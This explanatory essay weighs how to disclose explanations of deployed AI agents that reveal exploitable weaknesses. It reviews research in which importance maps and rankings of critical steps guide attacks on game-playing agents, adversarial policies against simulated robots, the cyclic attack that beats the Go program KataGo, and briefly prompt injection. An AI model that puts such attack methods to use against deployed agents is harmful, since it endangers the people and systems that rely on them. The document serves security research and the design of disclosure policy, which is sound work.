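# Disclosing explanations of deployed AI agents when they reveal exploitable weaknesses

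## Explanations, weaknesses and the three ways of disclosing them

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over time in response to what it observes. Agents play games, set traffic signals, steer robots and carry out tasks on computers. Most run on neural networks that even their developers cannot interpret directly, so researchers have built methods to explain why an agent acts as it does. These explanations can help a developer repair the agent and an operator decide when to trust it, but an attacker can also use them to find the agent's weaknesses. Anyone who has such an explanation of a deployed agent must therefore decide whether to disclose it to the developer first, to a limited group, or to everyone.

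### Agents, policies and critical steps

Imagine a robot that carries medicines through a hospital. Several times a second, its software takes in a camera image and picks an action: go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which way it faces and who is standing in front of it. An episode is one whole run from the pharmacy to a ward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights.

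Developers often produce such a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as π(a|s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. They write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

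Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failure, without the usual discount on later rewards. Q is then the chance of a delivery. Halfway down a long corridor, Q might be 0.94 for stopping briefly and 0.95 for driving on. At the junction by the lifts, it might be 0.95 for turning right and 0.10 for turning left. The junction is a critical step, a moment when the agent's action strongly affects the final result. One simple measure is the gap between the highest and lowest Q in a state, which is 0.01 in the corridor and 0.85 at the junction. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) proposes a similar way to flag critical states, based on how far the outcomes of the alternative actions diverge.

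### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation output is anything produced by analyzing why an agent acts as it does. Cheng and colleagues sort the methods that produce these outputs into four levels.

A feature-level explanation identifies the parts of an observation that most influence an action. Cheng and colleagues describe a method for Atari video games that alters small patches of the screen and records how much the policy's choice changes. This produces an importance map that is bright where altering the screen affects the choice. For the robot, the map would be a camera image with a few bright patches. Gozlan and Goldman point out that such a map covers a single moment and leaves out what the action leads to later.

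State-level explanations pick out the critical steps in an episode. StateMask, one such method, trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at some steps while keeping the final reward unchanged. A step is critical if randomising the action there would change the reward. For the robot, the output might be a ranking of steps with the junction by the lifts at the top.

A dataset-level explanation identifies the training examples that most shaped the policy, such as the 200 practice runs from one corridor that taught the robot to turn where it does. It takes a lot of computation to produce and does not explain individual decisions.

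A model-level explanation makes the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree or a list of extracted rules such as "if there is a yellow strip ahead on the right, turn right".

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead sorts methods by whether they explain the whole policy (176 works), a single action (90) or a sequence of interactions (13). The four levels are more useful here because each can show an attacker a different thing to exploit, whether an object to tamper with, a moment to attack, data to corrupt or a rule to use against the agent.

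Explanations also differ in fidelity, which is how accurately they describe the agent. Researchers commonly test this by removing or disturbing whatever the explanation marks as important and measuring how much worse the agent does. A large drop means high fidelity. An attacker also wants to make the agent fail by disturbing the important parts, so a good score on this test is evidence that the explanation would help an attacker choose targets.

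### How an importance map becomes an attack plan

Suppose a technician expects the robot to be using the ward sign at the junction and makes an importance map of its view there. The sign and the lift doors are dark on the map, and the only bright patch is a strip of yellow tape on the floor. Cleaners had put the tape down for another purpose, and it happened to lie at every right turn during training.

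This is a bug to the technician, but it also gives a thief who wants the medicines most of a plan. The map shows that the strip matters, and the strip lies in a public corridor, where the thief can cover it with a mat or lay a second strip that leads towards the loading bay. The thief would still need one trial run, because the map shows that the strip influences the robot but not what the robot will do when the strip changes.

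Suppose the camera can see 40 objects at the junction and only one matters. Without the map, a thief who tampers with one object per run, in random order, needs 20.5 runs on average to hit the right one, and staff might well notice before then. With the map, the thief needs one run. This difference is the attacker uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves, or how many fewer resources the attack takes, with the explanation than without it.

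The hospital is invented, but the type of attack is real. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how researchers defeated a sign-recognition system by putting black and white stickers on road signs. In a game, instead of altering the surroundings, an attacker can use an adversarial policy, which is an opponent trained to act in the shared environment in ways that make one particular agent, the victim, fail. Researchers have measured attacks guided by explanations on several game-playing agents, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that security deserves careful thought before anyone makes an explanation system public or easily accessible, especially in safety-critical or competitive settings.

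### What the attacker can already reach

The uplift depends on what the attacker had to begin with. Three degrees of access matter for agents.

An attacker who holds the weights can run the policy on a private computer, compute how each part of an image affects each action, and rehearse an attack without anyone noticing. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. Under their definitions, an attack by someone who has the weights but not the training data is grey-box.

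Query access means the attacker can submit inputs and see the responses, as a customer of an online service can. Attacks that rely on it are black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system. A patient attacker can still learn a lot from queries, for example by altering an image patch by patch and recording how the responses change, which is how the Atari maps were made.

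Someone who can only watch the agent act has the least access to it. The thief in the corridor sees the robot turn right every day but cannot feed it test images, and so can experiment only in the corridor.

An attacker who has the agent's weights could produce the importance map themselves, so receiving it only saves them work. The thief, who doesn't have the weights, could not. The same map can therefore help attackers a little if the agent's weights are free to download, and a great deal if outsiders can only observe its behaviour.

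### Levels of detail

A disclosure does not have to include everything its author knows. Its contents can be separated into at least five levels of detail, which might look like this for the robot.

| Level of detail | What the recipient learns about the robot |
|---|---|
| Existence | Its navigation has a weakness. |
| Severity | A passer-by with no access to the software can divert a load of medicines. |
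| Triggering situations | It goes wrong at junctions where someone has covered or moved the floor marking. |
| Recipe | Which tape to lay, where, at what angle and how long before the robot arrives. |
| Working code | A program that takes a floor plan and prints the tape layout for any chosen destination. |

Security practice already treats some of these separately. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide from American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, describes an ideal private report as a write-up with an impact assessment and a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the attack works). Under the guide, the public record should include the root cause and a severity score.

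A disclosure can also stop near the top of the table. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies gave a rough severity, saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They had told the US government beforehand.

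Explanations don't fit this ladder well. In ordinary software, someone who knows which component fails often still has much work to do before they can exploit it. The robot's explanation, "the floor marking at the junction", describes the triggering situation, and anyone with a roll of tape can turn that into a recipe within minutes. A ranking of critical steps leaves an attacker more to do, since it shows when an action matters but not how to make the agent choose the wrong one.

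### Three disclosure rules

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre for software flaws, adds that the two sides negotiate the publication date, sometimes through a third party, and publish jointly, typically without the proof of concept. Under the CISA guide, the developer acknowledges the report within a set time, such as two to three business days, judges its severity, prepares a fix and lets the finder check it. Only people involved in the repair should know about the flaw in the meantime, since each additional person makes a leak more likely.

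A restricted audit report is a full report for named recipients, often with a shortened or redacted public version. For the robot, the recipients might be the manufacturer, the hospital and a safety regulator, while patients read that an audit found one serious navigation fault. The full text may stay restricted permanently, whereas coordinated disclosure includes a plan to publish from the start. Software security has a similar practice. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* allows for disclosure to a limited group when there are few users and the vendor reaches all of them.

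Full publication means releasing the finding to everyone at once, with enough detail to reproduce it. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, this typically includes code that carries out the attack, and the finder may warn the vendor shortly before, at the same time or not at all. For an agent, the published material could be the importance map, recordings of failed episodes and the trained adversarial policy.

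Saying nothing is also possible, though CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes of silence are hard to find because the cases are hidden. Silence also does not prevent independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same weakness.

### Why a learned policy is harder to mend than a line of code

These rules developed around software, where a weakness is often in an identifiable piece of code that a programmer can rewrite, test and release. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what would count as a patch for an AI system, and whether computer security's disclosure practices would carry over.

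The robot's habit of following the yellow strip came from its training data and training procedure together. It is stored in the weights along with everything else the robot can do, not as a separate rule. The obvious repair is to retrain the robot with strips in random places. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop, warns that retraining can be expensive, can make a system worse at its normal work, and is sometimes not feasible. The retrained robot might also start to rely on the skirting board, which nobody would know without new tests.

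Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training among the most promising defences. Developers train a system on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. This tends to make the system less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

Some repairs don't change the policy. Cheng and colleagues describe one that searches for better actions at the critical steps of lost episodes and stores them in a look-up table. The running agent checks the table first and uses its policy only when the current state has no entry. This is close to a patch, but it covers only the states in the table. Resuming training from the critical states changes the policy itself, but risks overfitting it to those few situations. The hospital could also bolt a cover over the tape, which would protect this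 junction without changing the robot.

Some weaknesses have no complete fix in sight. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. In the older SQL injection attack, an attacker smuggles commands into a database through a form field, and programmers can prevent this by keeping data separate from commands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will ever allow the same fix because inside the model there is "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore advises organisations to manage the remaining risk through careful design and operation. If disclosure had to wait for a complete fix, it might never happen.

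It can also be unclear what needs fixing and who should fix it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of an organisation's safety or security rules. The robot's trust in yellow tape probably qualifies. But Musser and colleagues observe that the line between an attack and ordinary behaviour is often unclear, as when someone wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. Similarly, a visitor who leaves a suitcase on the strip is not attacking the robot. Musser and colleagues add that where many devices run their own locally adjusted versions of one model, an attack or its remedy may not work on all of them. Other flaws affect many developers' systems. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately.

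## Experiments that use an agent's explanation to attack it

The hospital robot is imaginary, so the thief's trial runs, about 20 without the importance map and one with it, are calculated rather than measured. Several research groups have measured attacks guided by explanations in games, where they can have an agent play thousands of times and count how often it wins.

These experiments differ widely in what the attacker can do. In some, the attacker can make the agent act randomly at chosen moments. In others, the attacker controls only an opponent in the same game, which is much closer to what an outsider could do to a deployed agent.

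### How EDGE and StateMask find critical steps

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of the same name that tries to identify which steps of a game decide its result. The method uses recordings of the states the agent met, the actions it took and the final result of each game, without needing the agent's weights or any way to query its policy. For the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the researchers trained EDGE on 21,500 episodes of up to 200 steps each.

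EDGE learns to predict the result of a game from its recording. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, turns each step into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs, then gives each step t a single value f_t, taking into account which steps resemble each other and which whole episodes do. The last stage is a weighted sum:

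score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀₀f₂₀₀

For games that end in a win or a loss, the model computes one such score for each outcome and converts the scores into probabilities. The weights are the explanation. If w₆₀ is large, the 60th step matters a lot to the result. The same weights apply to every episode, so the basic output is a ranking of step numbers. In Pong, the model identified the winner correctly in 99.9% of test episodes.

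Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervene in the game instead of only recording it. Their method requires a running copy of the agent whose actions the user can overrule, though it doesn't require the weights. They call the second network, which randomises some of the agent's actions, the mask. If η(π̄) is the agent's average total reward when left alone and η(π) is its average with the mask switched on, training minimises

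|η(π) − η(π̄)|.

A mask that never intervened would bring this difference to zero and explain nothing, so the method also pushes the mask to intervene often. In Pong, the trained mask randomises the agent's actions while the ball moves away from the agent and doesn't intervene as the ball comes back. The less likely the mask is to intervene in a state, the more important that state is. Over ten games, turning the mask on changed the agents' average reward by 5.17% on average, so the mask had mostly found steps that didn't matter.

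### Forcing random actions at critical steps

To turn EDGE into an attack, Guo and colleagues used it to explain 2,000 games that the Pong agent won and picked the 30 steps that ranked highest across all of them. They then ran 500 new games, forcing the agent to act at random at those steps. The agent's win rate fell by 65.47 percentage points.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues ran a similar attack over 500 games, randomising the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest. Their Pong agent's win rate fell by 84.90 points. When they used EDGE to choose 10% of steps for the same agent, the win rate fell by 63.04 points, about 22 points less. The earlier EDGE figure can't be compared directly with StateMask's, because it came from a different agent and a different number of steps.

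Any agent forced to act at random for a seventh of a game may perform worse, so measuring attacker uplift requires a control in which the attacker picks those steps at random. Neither paper includes one, even in its supplement. Both compare explanation methods with one another.

Some of the rival methods did so badly that they can serve as a rough substitute for a random baseline. One of them, Value-max, ranks a state by how much reward the agent can expect from there. Randomising the agent's actions in the 10% of steps that Value-max ranked highest in Pong lost the agent only 0.40 points, so disrupting a tenth of a game can have little effect. However, Value-max doesn't choose steps at random. It might systematically favour moments when the agent is already winning comfortably, and so do worse than chance.

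Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, did compare their attack with one on randomly chosen frames. Their method needs even less information than EDGE, since it learns from video and final scores without any record of the agent's actions. One network predicts the score from the frames. A second gives each frame a mark between 0 and 1, and is trained to pick out a few frames that are enough to predict the score, leaving only frames that don't help predict it. In Pong, the attack that used these marks improved by 50.35% on an attack on 30 randomly selected frames and, in a separate comparison, by 18.63% on EDGE. Among these experiments, this is the most direct evidence that knowing the critical steps helps an attacker, at least in Pong.

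A simple method can also find them. The supplement to *EDGE* tests a rule that attacks wherever the policy has the largest gap between the probabilities of its most likely and least likely actions. This resembles the gap in Q that marked out the junction by the lifts. With 30 steps in Pong, the agent lost 62.33 points under the simple rule and 65.47 under EDGE, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With only ten steps, EDGE had a clearer lead, at 61.87 points against 50.34. The simple rule requires the policy's action probabilities, which an outside observer can't see, but anyone who has the weights of such an agent could get most of the attack's effect with a few lines of code.

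Outside Pong, the choice of explanation method sometimes made little difference. Guo and colleagues tried five methods in *You Shall Not Pass*, a simulated game in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a line. The runner lost between 29 and 35 points whichever method they used.

Better explanations also lose their advantage as the attacker disrupts more of the game. Cheng, Wu and colleagues compared four methods in the strategy game StarCraft II. When the attacker disrupted 10% of steps, the agent's win rate fell by 70 to 83 points, depending on the method. At 30%, it fell by 97 points with all four, presumably because it had reached zero. The advantage lasted in some games, such as the board game Breakthrough, where StateMask still led by more than 50 points at 30%. In general, though, a ranking of critical steps helps most when an attacker can interfere only briefly,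 for example by jamming a robot's radio link for a second or two before staff notice.

### Attacking and repairing with the same explanation

Both groups also used their explanations to repair the agents. EDGE used the look-up table of better actions described in the previous section. The researchers filled it by replaying each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive critical steps. StateMask resumed training from the critical steps. The results table gives the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

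| Game | EDGE: attack | EDGE: repair | StateMask: attack | StateMask: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −65.47 | +2.75 | −84.90 | +1.87 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −35.13 | +2.91 | −35.93 | +2.42 |
| Kick and Defend (penalty shoot-out) | −43.47 | +1.21 | −28.37 | +1.37 |
| Connect 4 | not tested | not tested | −35.37 | +2.40 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | not tested | not tested | −29.94 | +0.47 |

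These figures make an explanation look 10 to 60 times more useful to an attacker than to a developer, but the comparison behind them is badly lopsided. A gap that large would be a strong argument for keeping explanations private if it held generally.

Part of the gap comes from how good these agents already were. StateMask's Pong agent won about 91% of its games, so an attack could lower its win rate by up to 91 percentage points, while a repair could raise it by only nine. The repair raised it by 1.87 points, about a fifth of the possible gain. Cheng, Wu and colleagues also tried their repair on weaker agents, most of them policies from halfway through training. These improved by 13.60 points in Pong, 37.60 in Connect 4 and 69.00 in Breakthrough.

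It is hard to say how much of that improvement came from the explanation. In Breakthrough, resuming training from steps chosen by the three rival methods gained between 65.80 and 68.80 points, almost as much as StateMask. An agent that has had only half its training will probably improve with more, wherever it resumes, and the experiment has no comparison with randomly chosen starting points.

A lack of room for improvement also doesn't explain why repair helped so little in *You Shall Not Pass*. Both groups downloaded their runner from the same public collection of agents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found that this runner lost 47% of its games to an ordinary blocker. Repair still added less than three points.

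A more basic difference is that the attack only needs a bad action, and almost any random action at a critical step is bad. The repair needs a good action, which a ranking of critical steps doesn't provide, so Guo and colleagues had to search for one by trial and error.

A stored action that helps in one game may lose another that the agent would have won anyway, because the same state can occur in both. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, raising the number of replays from 10 to 20 increased the gain in Pong from 2.75 to 4.84 points, but 30 replays reduced it to 0.80. *EDGE* also tested training the policy directly on the better actions, but this barely worked because the network often forgot what it had learned.

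EDGE did much better when its explanation identified a cause that developers could remove. In a further test, the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* faced a blocker with an adversarial policy. In the games the runner lost, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps at which the blocker deliberately fell to the ground. Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, and the runner's win rate against it rose by 35.30 points. In the same game, the attack that used EDGE had lowered the runner's win rate by 35.13 points. The explanation therefore helped the defender about as much as it had helped the attacker, in a case where the runner had plenty of room to improve and there was an obvious thing to change.

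### An attacker who can already force actions

The random-action attack also assumes a very powerful attacker. Someone who can override the hospital robot's actions has presumably broken into its control software and could drive it to the loading bay directly, so they would have little use for a list of the moments when a random turn does the most harm.

The attack closely resembles the fidelity test from the previous section. Guo and colleagues point out that, unlike the test, their attack applies a ranking from old games to new ones. The fall of 65 points is therefore good evidence that EDGE finds steps that matter, but much weaker evidence about the danger of publishing them. The supplement to *EDGE* suggests a more realistic attack, in which the attacker alters what the agent observes only at the critical steps, but leaves it to future work.

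*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a more recent experiment with a similar limitation, explains an agent by drawing a map of its behaviour. The map groups similar situations, labels the groups in English and connects them with arrows for the agent's actions. Two extra networks estimate, for each group, how much reward the agent can still expect and how likely it is to break a safety rule. The method works on any fixed policy without access to its internals. A safety engineer would want to see the risk estimates, but an attacker could also use them to find where the agent is closest to an accident.

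Shefin and colleagues used the explanations to guide an attack that reduced an agent's safety by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. They then made the agent significantly safer without retraining it, by adding a safety shield and a separate safe policy. An attacker who can interfere half the time might do great damage with a poor explanation or none, so the 72% measures the effect of the whole attack, not how much the explanation added to it.

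### An opponent that only shares the agent's world

Gleave and colleagues restricted the attacker to controlling another player in the same game as the victim. They compare this to a pedestrian, who can affect what a self-driving car sees by moving in front of it but can't edit the camera image. The attacker can play against the victim as often as they like and see its actions, but has no access to its weights. Like many deployed systems, the victim doesn't learn during the attack.

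The victims were simulated robots from the public collection. Each had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of its opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. The researchers trained each adversarial policy for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and rewarded it only for winning. One training run took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, the resulting blocker won 86% of games, against 47% for an ordinary blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversarial policy learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, kneeling worked less well than ordinary wrestling.

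The researchers produced their explanations only after the attack, to find out why it worked. They recorded the activity inside the victim's network while it played ordinary opponents, and fitted a statistical model to it. They then used the model to measure how likely the network's activity was in other games. The activity was least likely against the adversarial policy, even less likely than against an opponent that moved at random. So the adversarial policy put the victim's network in a state it rarely or never reached in normal play.

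In the second test, the researchers fixed the part of the runner's input that shows the blocker's position, so that the blocker always appeared to be in a typical starting pose. This blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. But the blinded runner lost 78% of its games to an ordinary blocker, so blinding was not a general fix. Guo and colleagues later blinded the runner only at the critical steps.

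If the developer had published only that the runner fails because it sees a blocker lying in a strange position, an attacker would still have had to train a policy to find a particular contortion that works. Gleave and colleagues also tested a limp opponent that exerted no force and one that moved at random, and each won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass*. The explanation gives the triggering situation but falls far short of instructions for an attack, unlike the strip of tape in the hospital. An attacker would have had less left to work out in the penalty shoot-out, where the limp and random opponents won between 30% and 50% of games against some victims.

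### What an explanation adds to the training

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses an explanation while training the adversarial policy. It extends the method of Gleave and colleagues by adding a term to the quantity that the policy is trained to maximise.

The new term rewards the attacker for small moves that cause large changes in the victim's behaviour. At each step, the attacker considers a different move from the one it made and predicts what the victim would then observe (ô) and do (â). It compares these with what the victim really observed (o) and did (a):

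L = ‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖

The first part is the change in the victim's action and the second is the change in its observation. L is large when the victim's observation barely changes but its action changes a lot.

A weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this term counts at each step. This is where the explanation comes in. The attacker computes a feature-level explanation of the victim, discards everything in the observation except the features that describe the attacker's own body, scales those by their importance, and checks how far the victim's predicted action moves. If I is the size of that movement, then

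λ = 1 / (1 + I).

If the action hardly changes (I = 0.25), the victim was reacting mainly to the attacker, and λ is 0.8. If it changes a lot (I = 4), the victim was reacting to something else, and λ is 0.2. The training therefore concentrates on moments when the attacker's movements can affect what the victim does.

In *You Shall Not Pass*, adversarial policies trained this way won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. They reached a 50% win rate after 11 million iterations instead of 20 million. In a simulated version of Pong, they won 100% of games, compared with 90% for the earlier method, and reached a 50% win rate after 1.0 million iterations instead of 1.3 million.

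The two methods differ by the whole extra term, so comparing them doesn't show that the explanation caused the difference. Wu and colleagues ran the necessary controls in *You Shall Not Pass*. With the extra term but a constant λ, the adversarial policies won about 50% of games, no better than the older method. With λ taken from a randomly generated explanation, they won about 40%. With any of three real explanation methods, they won about 60%. Real explanations raised the win rate by about 10 percentage points over a constant λ and 20 over a random explanation. Among these experiments, this is the cleanest measurement of how much an explanation helps an attacker, because the attacker has realistic powers and only the explanation changes.

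The gain to an attacker is modest. At the speed Gleave and colleagues reported, 11 million steps instead of 20 million would save about three and a half hours on four processor cores, before counting the time the extra networks take.

Luck in training may affect an attack's success more than the explanation does. The older method won 86% of games in the original publication by Gleave and colleagues, who reported the best of five training runs. It won only about 50% when Wu and colleagues reran it and averaged over eight runs, a drop they attribute to the choice of starting conditions. An attacker needs only one good policy, so running the older method several times and keeping the best result might help more than adding an explanation.

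### Retraining the victim

One defence is to train the victim against the adversarial policy. Wu and colleagues did this, and the retrained victims won more than 95% of games against the opponent that had beaten them. This fixed the published weakness, but the retrained runner won only 16.3% of games against an ordinary blocker. The retrained Pong player won 41.4% against an ordinary opponent.

Wu and colleagues suspected that mixing ordinary opponents into the retraining would prevent this. Gleave and colleagues had already tried such a mixture in *You Shall Not Pass*. It cut the adversarial blocker's win rate to around 10%, while the runner's loss rate against an ordinary blocker rose by only nine percentage points.

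They then trained a new adversarial policy against the repaired runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, and it also beat the original runner. It had to win in a different way, by lying where the runner would trip over it, which suggests that retraining had stopped the sight of the blocker from disrupting the runner. Under coordinated disclosure, publication would follow a fix, but that fix may protect against little besides the reported attack. Attackers would learn from the publication that the general approach works.

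### Explanations an attacker can compute alone

In all of these experiments, the people playing the attacker produced the explanation themselves. The table shows what they needed, which never included the victim's weights.

| Work | What the attacker needs | Amount in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Recorded states, actions and results | 21,500 episodes of Pong |
| Liu and colleagues | Video and final scores | 21,500 episodes of Pong |
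| Cheng, Wu and colleagues | A running copy whose actions the attacker can overrule | 20,000 training steps in Pong, 80 million in StarCraft II |
| Gleave and colleagues | A fixed victim to play against (no explanation used) | 20 million steps |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed victim to play against, and sight of what it observes and does | 11 million iterations to win half the games |

Based on the figures in the supplement to *EDGE*, training the explanation model for Pong takes about 12 hours on a server with four graphics processors. Keeping EDGE's ranking secret from someone who already has the recordings would therefore delay them by only half a day.

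The attacker built by Wu and colleagues doesn't have the victim's policy, so it trains a copy that imitates the victim's observed behaviour and computes the explanation from the copy. When the researchers gave the attacker the real policy instead, the win rate stayed about the same. An exact explanation from the developer would therefore probably have added nothing to what this attacker could work out from play.

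These attacks depend on having free access to the agent. The agents attacked in these games were either free to download or trained by the researchers, who could run them at full speed and restart them whenever they liked. The hospital thief has no such access to the robot. If the robot makes 50 deliveries a day, recording 21,500 of them would take 430 days. If it makes five decisions a second, 20 million steps of practice against it would take 46 days without a break, and the thief would have to practice in a corridor full of staff.

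The thief also can't see what the robot's camera sees. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's observations. This is reasonable in a game where both players receive the same information, and they acknowledge that the attack would be harder without that knowledge. For an agent like the robot, a published explanation could replace more than a year of watching. These experiments don't measure that case, where the uplift could be much larger than 10 points.

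The researchers published nearly everything. Wu and colleagues released the game environments, victim agents, code and trained adversarial policies, and the other groups released their code. This carried little risk because nobody depends on agents that play simulated games such as sumo wrestling, though the same code can explain other agents. The supplement to *EDGE* compares the method to open-source software, which helps criminals but also benefits everyone else. The impact statement in *StateMask* warns that the method could magnify bias in agents but doesn't mention attacks, although the paper demonstrates them in ten games.

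## The published weakness in the Go program KataGo

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had users, unlike the simulated wrestlers and runners. David Wu released it in 2019, and it became the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Amateurs and professionals practise against it and use it to analyse their games. In November 2022 researchers published a way to beat it, and over the next year and a half they and KataGo's developers took turns attacking and repairing it.

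In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points touching a group are its liberties. A player who fills all of a group's liberties captures it and takes it off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then looks ahead by trying out moves and replies. Each position it examines counts as one visit, and more visits make it stronger.

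### Training against a frozen opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) extended the method that Gleave and colleagues had used on simulated wrestlers. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but the researchers chose to let their attacker only query the network. The same attack could therefore work on a commercial program that customers can run but not inspect.

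KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network loses almost every game to a superhuman opponent and so has little to learn from, so training started against an early, weak version of KataGo, taken from the full training history its developers publish. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the researchers switched to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further.

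The first adversary won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them. The computer rules used in these games have no such step, so a dead stone left on the board can keep the territory around it from counting. The adversary left a few dead stones inside KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

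Wang and colleagues patched this weakness with a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and it exploited a different weakness. The adversary builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties one by one, and captures the whole ring at once. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack.

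KataGo has many chances to save the ring, and a human amateur would take one of them. But for most of the game its network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits per move, a setting the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing better Go.

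### What people could do with the explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the attack in two very different ways. One is the strategy just described, which anyone who knows the rules can follow. The other is an analysis of activity inside KataGo's network.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, according to the researchers' page *Human games*. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

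The strategy seems to have transferred to other programs better than the trained adversary did. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, while Pelrine won six of nine against Leela Zero. This comparison somewhat overstates Pelrine's advantage, because Leela Zero used 4,096 visits in those nine games and, according to a player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, 40,000 in the adversary's games. The adversary was also using KataGo's network to predict Leela Zero's replies. But Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. A person who understands the idea can adapt it to a new opponent, which the adversary could not do without more training.

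It's less clear how much the written explanation contributed. Pelrine worked from game records and was already a strong player, and nobody has compared players who read the explanation with players who saw only the games.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, a few channels (separate streams of numbers within a layer) differed sharply. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that its developers had trained to resist the attack. This suggests that the channels are related to the weakness, but the researchers did not alter them to see whether KataGo then played rings better or worse. They present the finding as a lead for further study and report no attack or defence that uses it.

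David Wu offered a third explanation in comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each layer. He suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. The count stops when a group has ends but can go round a ring more than once, so a ring with four liberties might register as having eight or twelve and look safe. In support, he reported that KataGo's misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring but leaves the rest of the fight intact. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

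A later experiment counts against part of this theory, because a network that can process the whole board at once had the same weakness. An attacker doesn't need to know which theory is right, since getting the program to build a ring and then surrounding the ring works either way.

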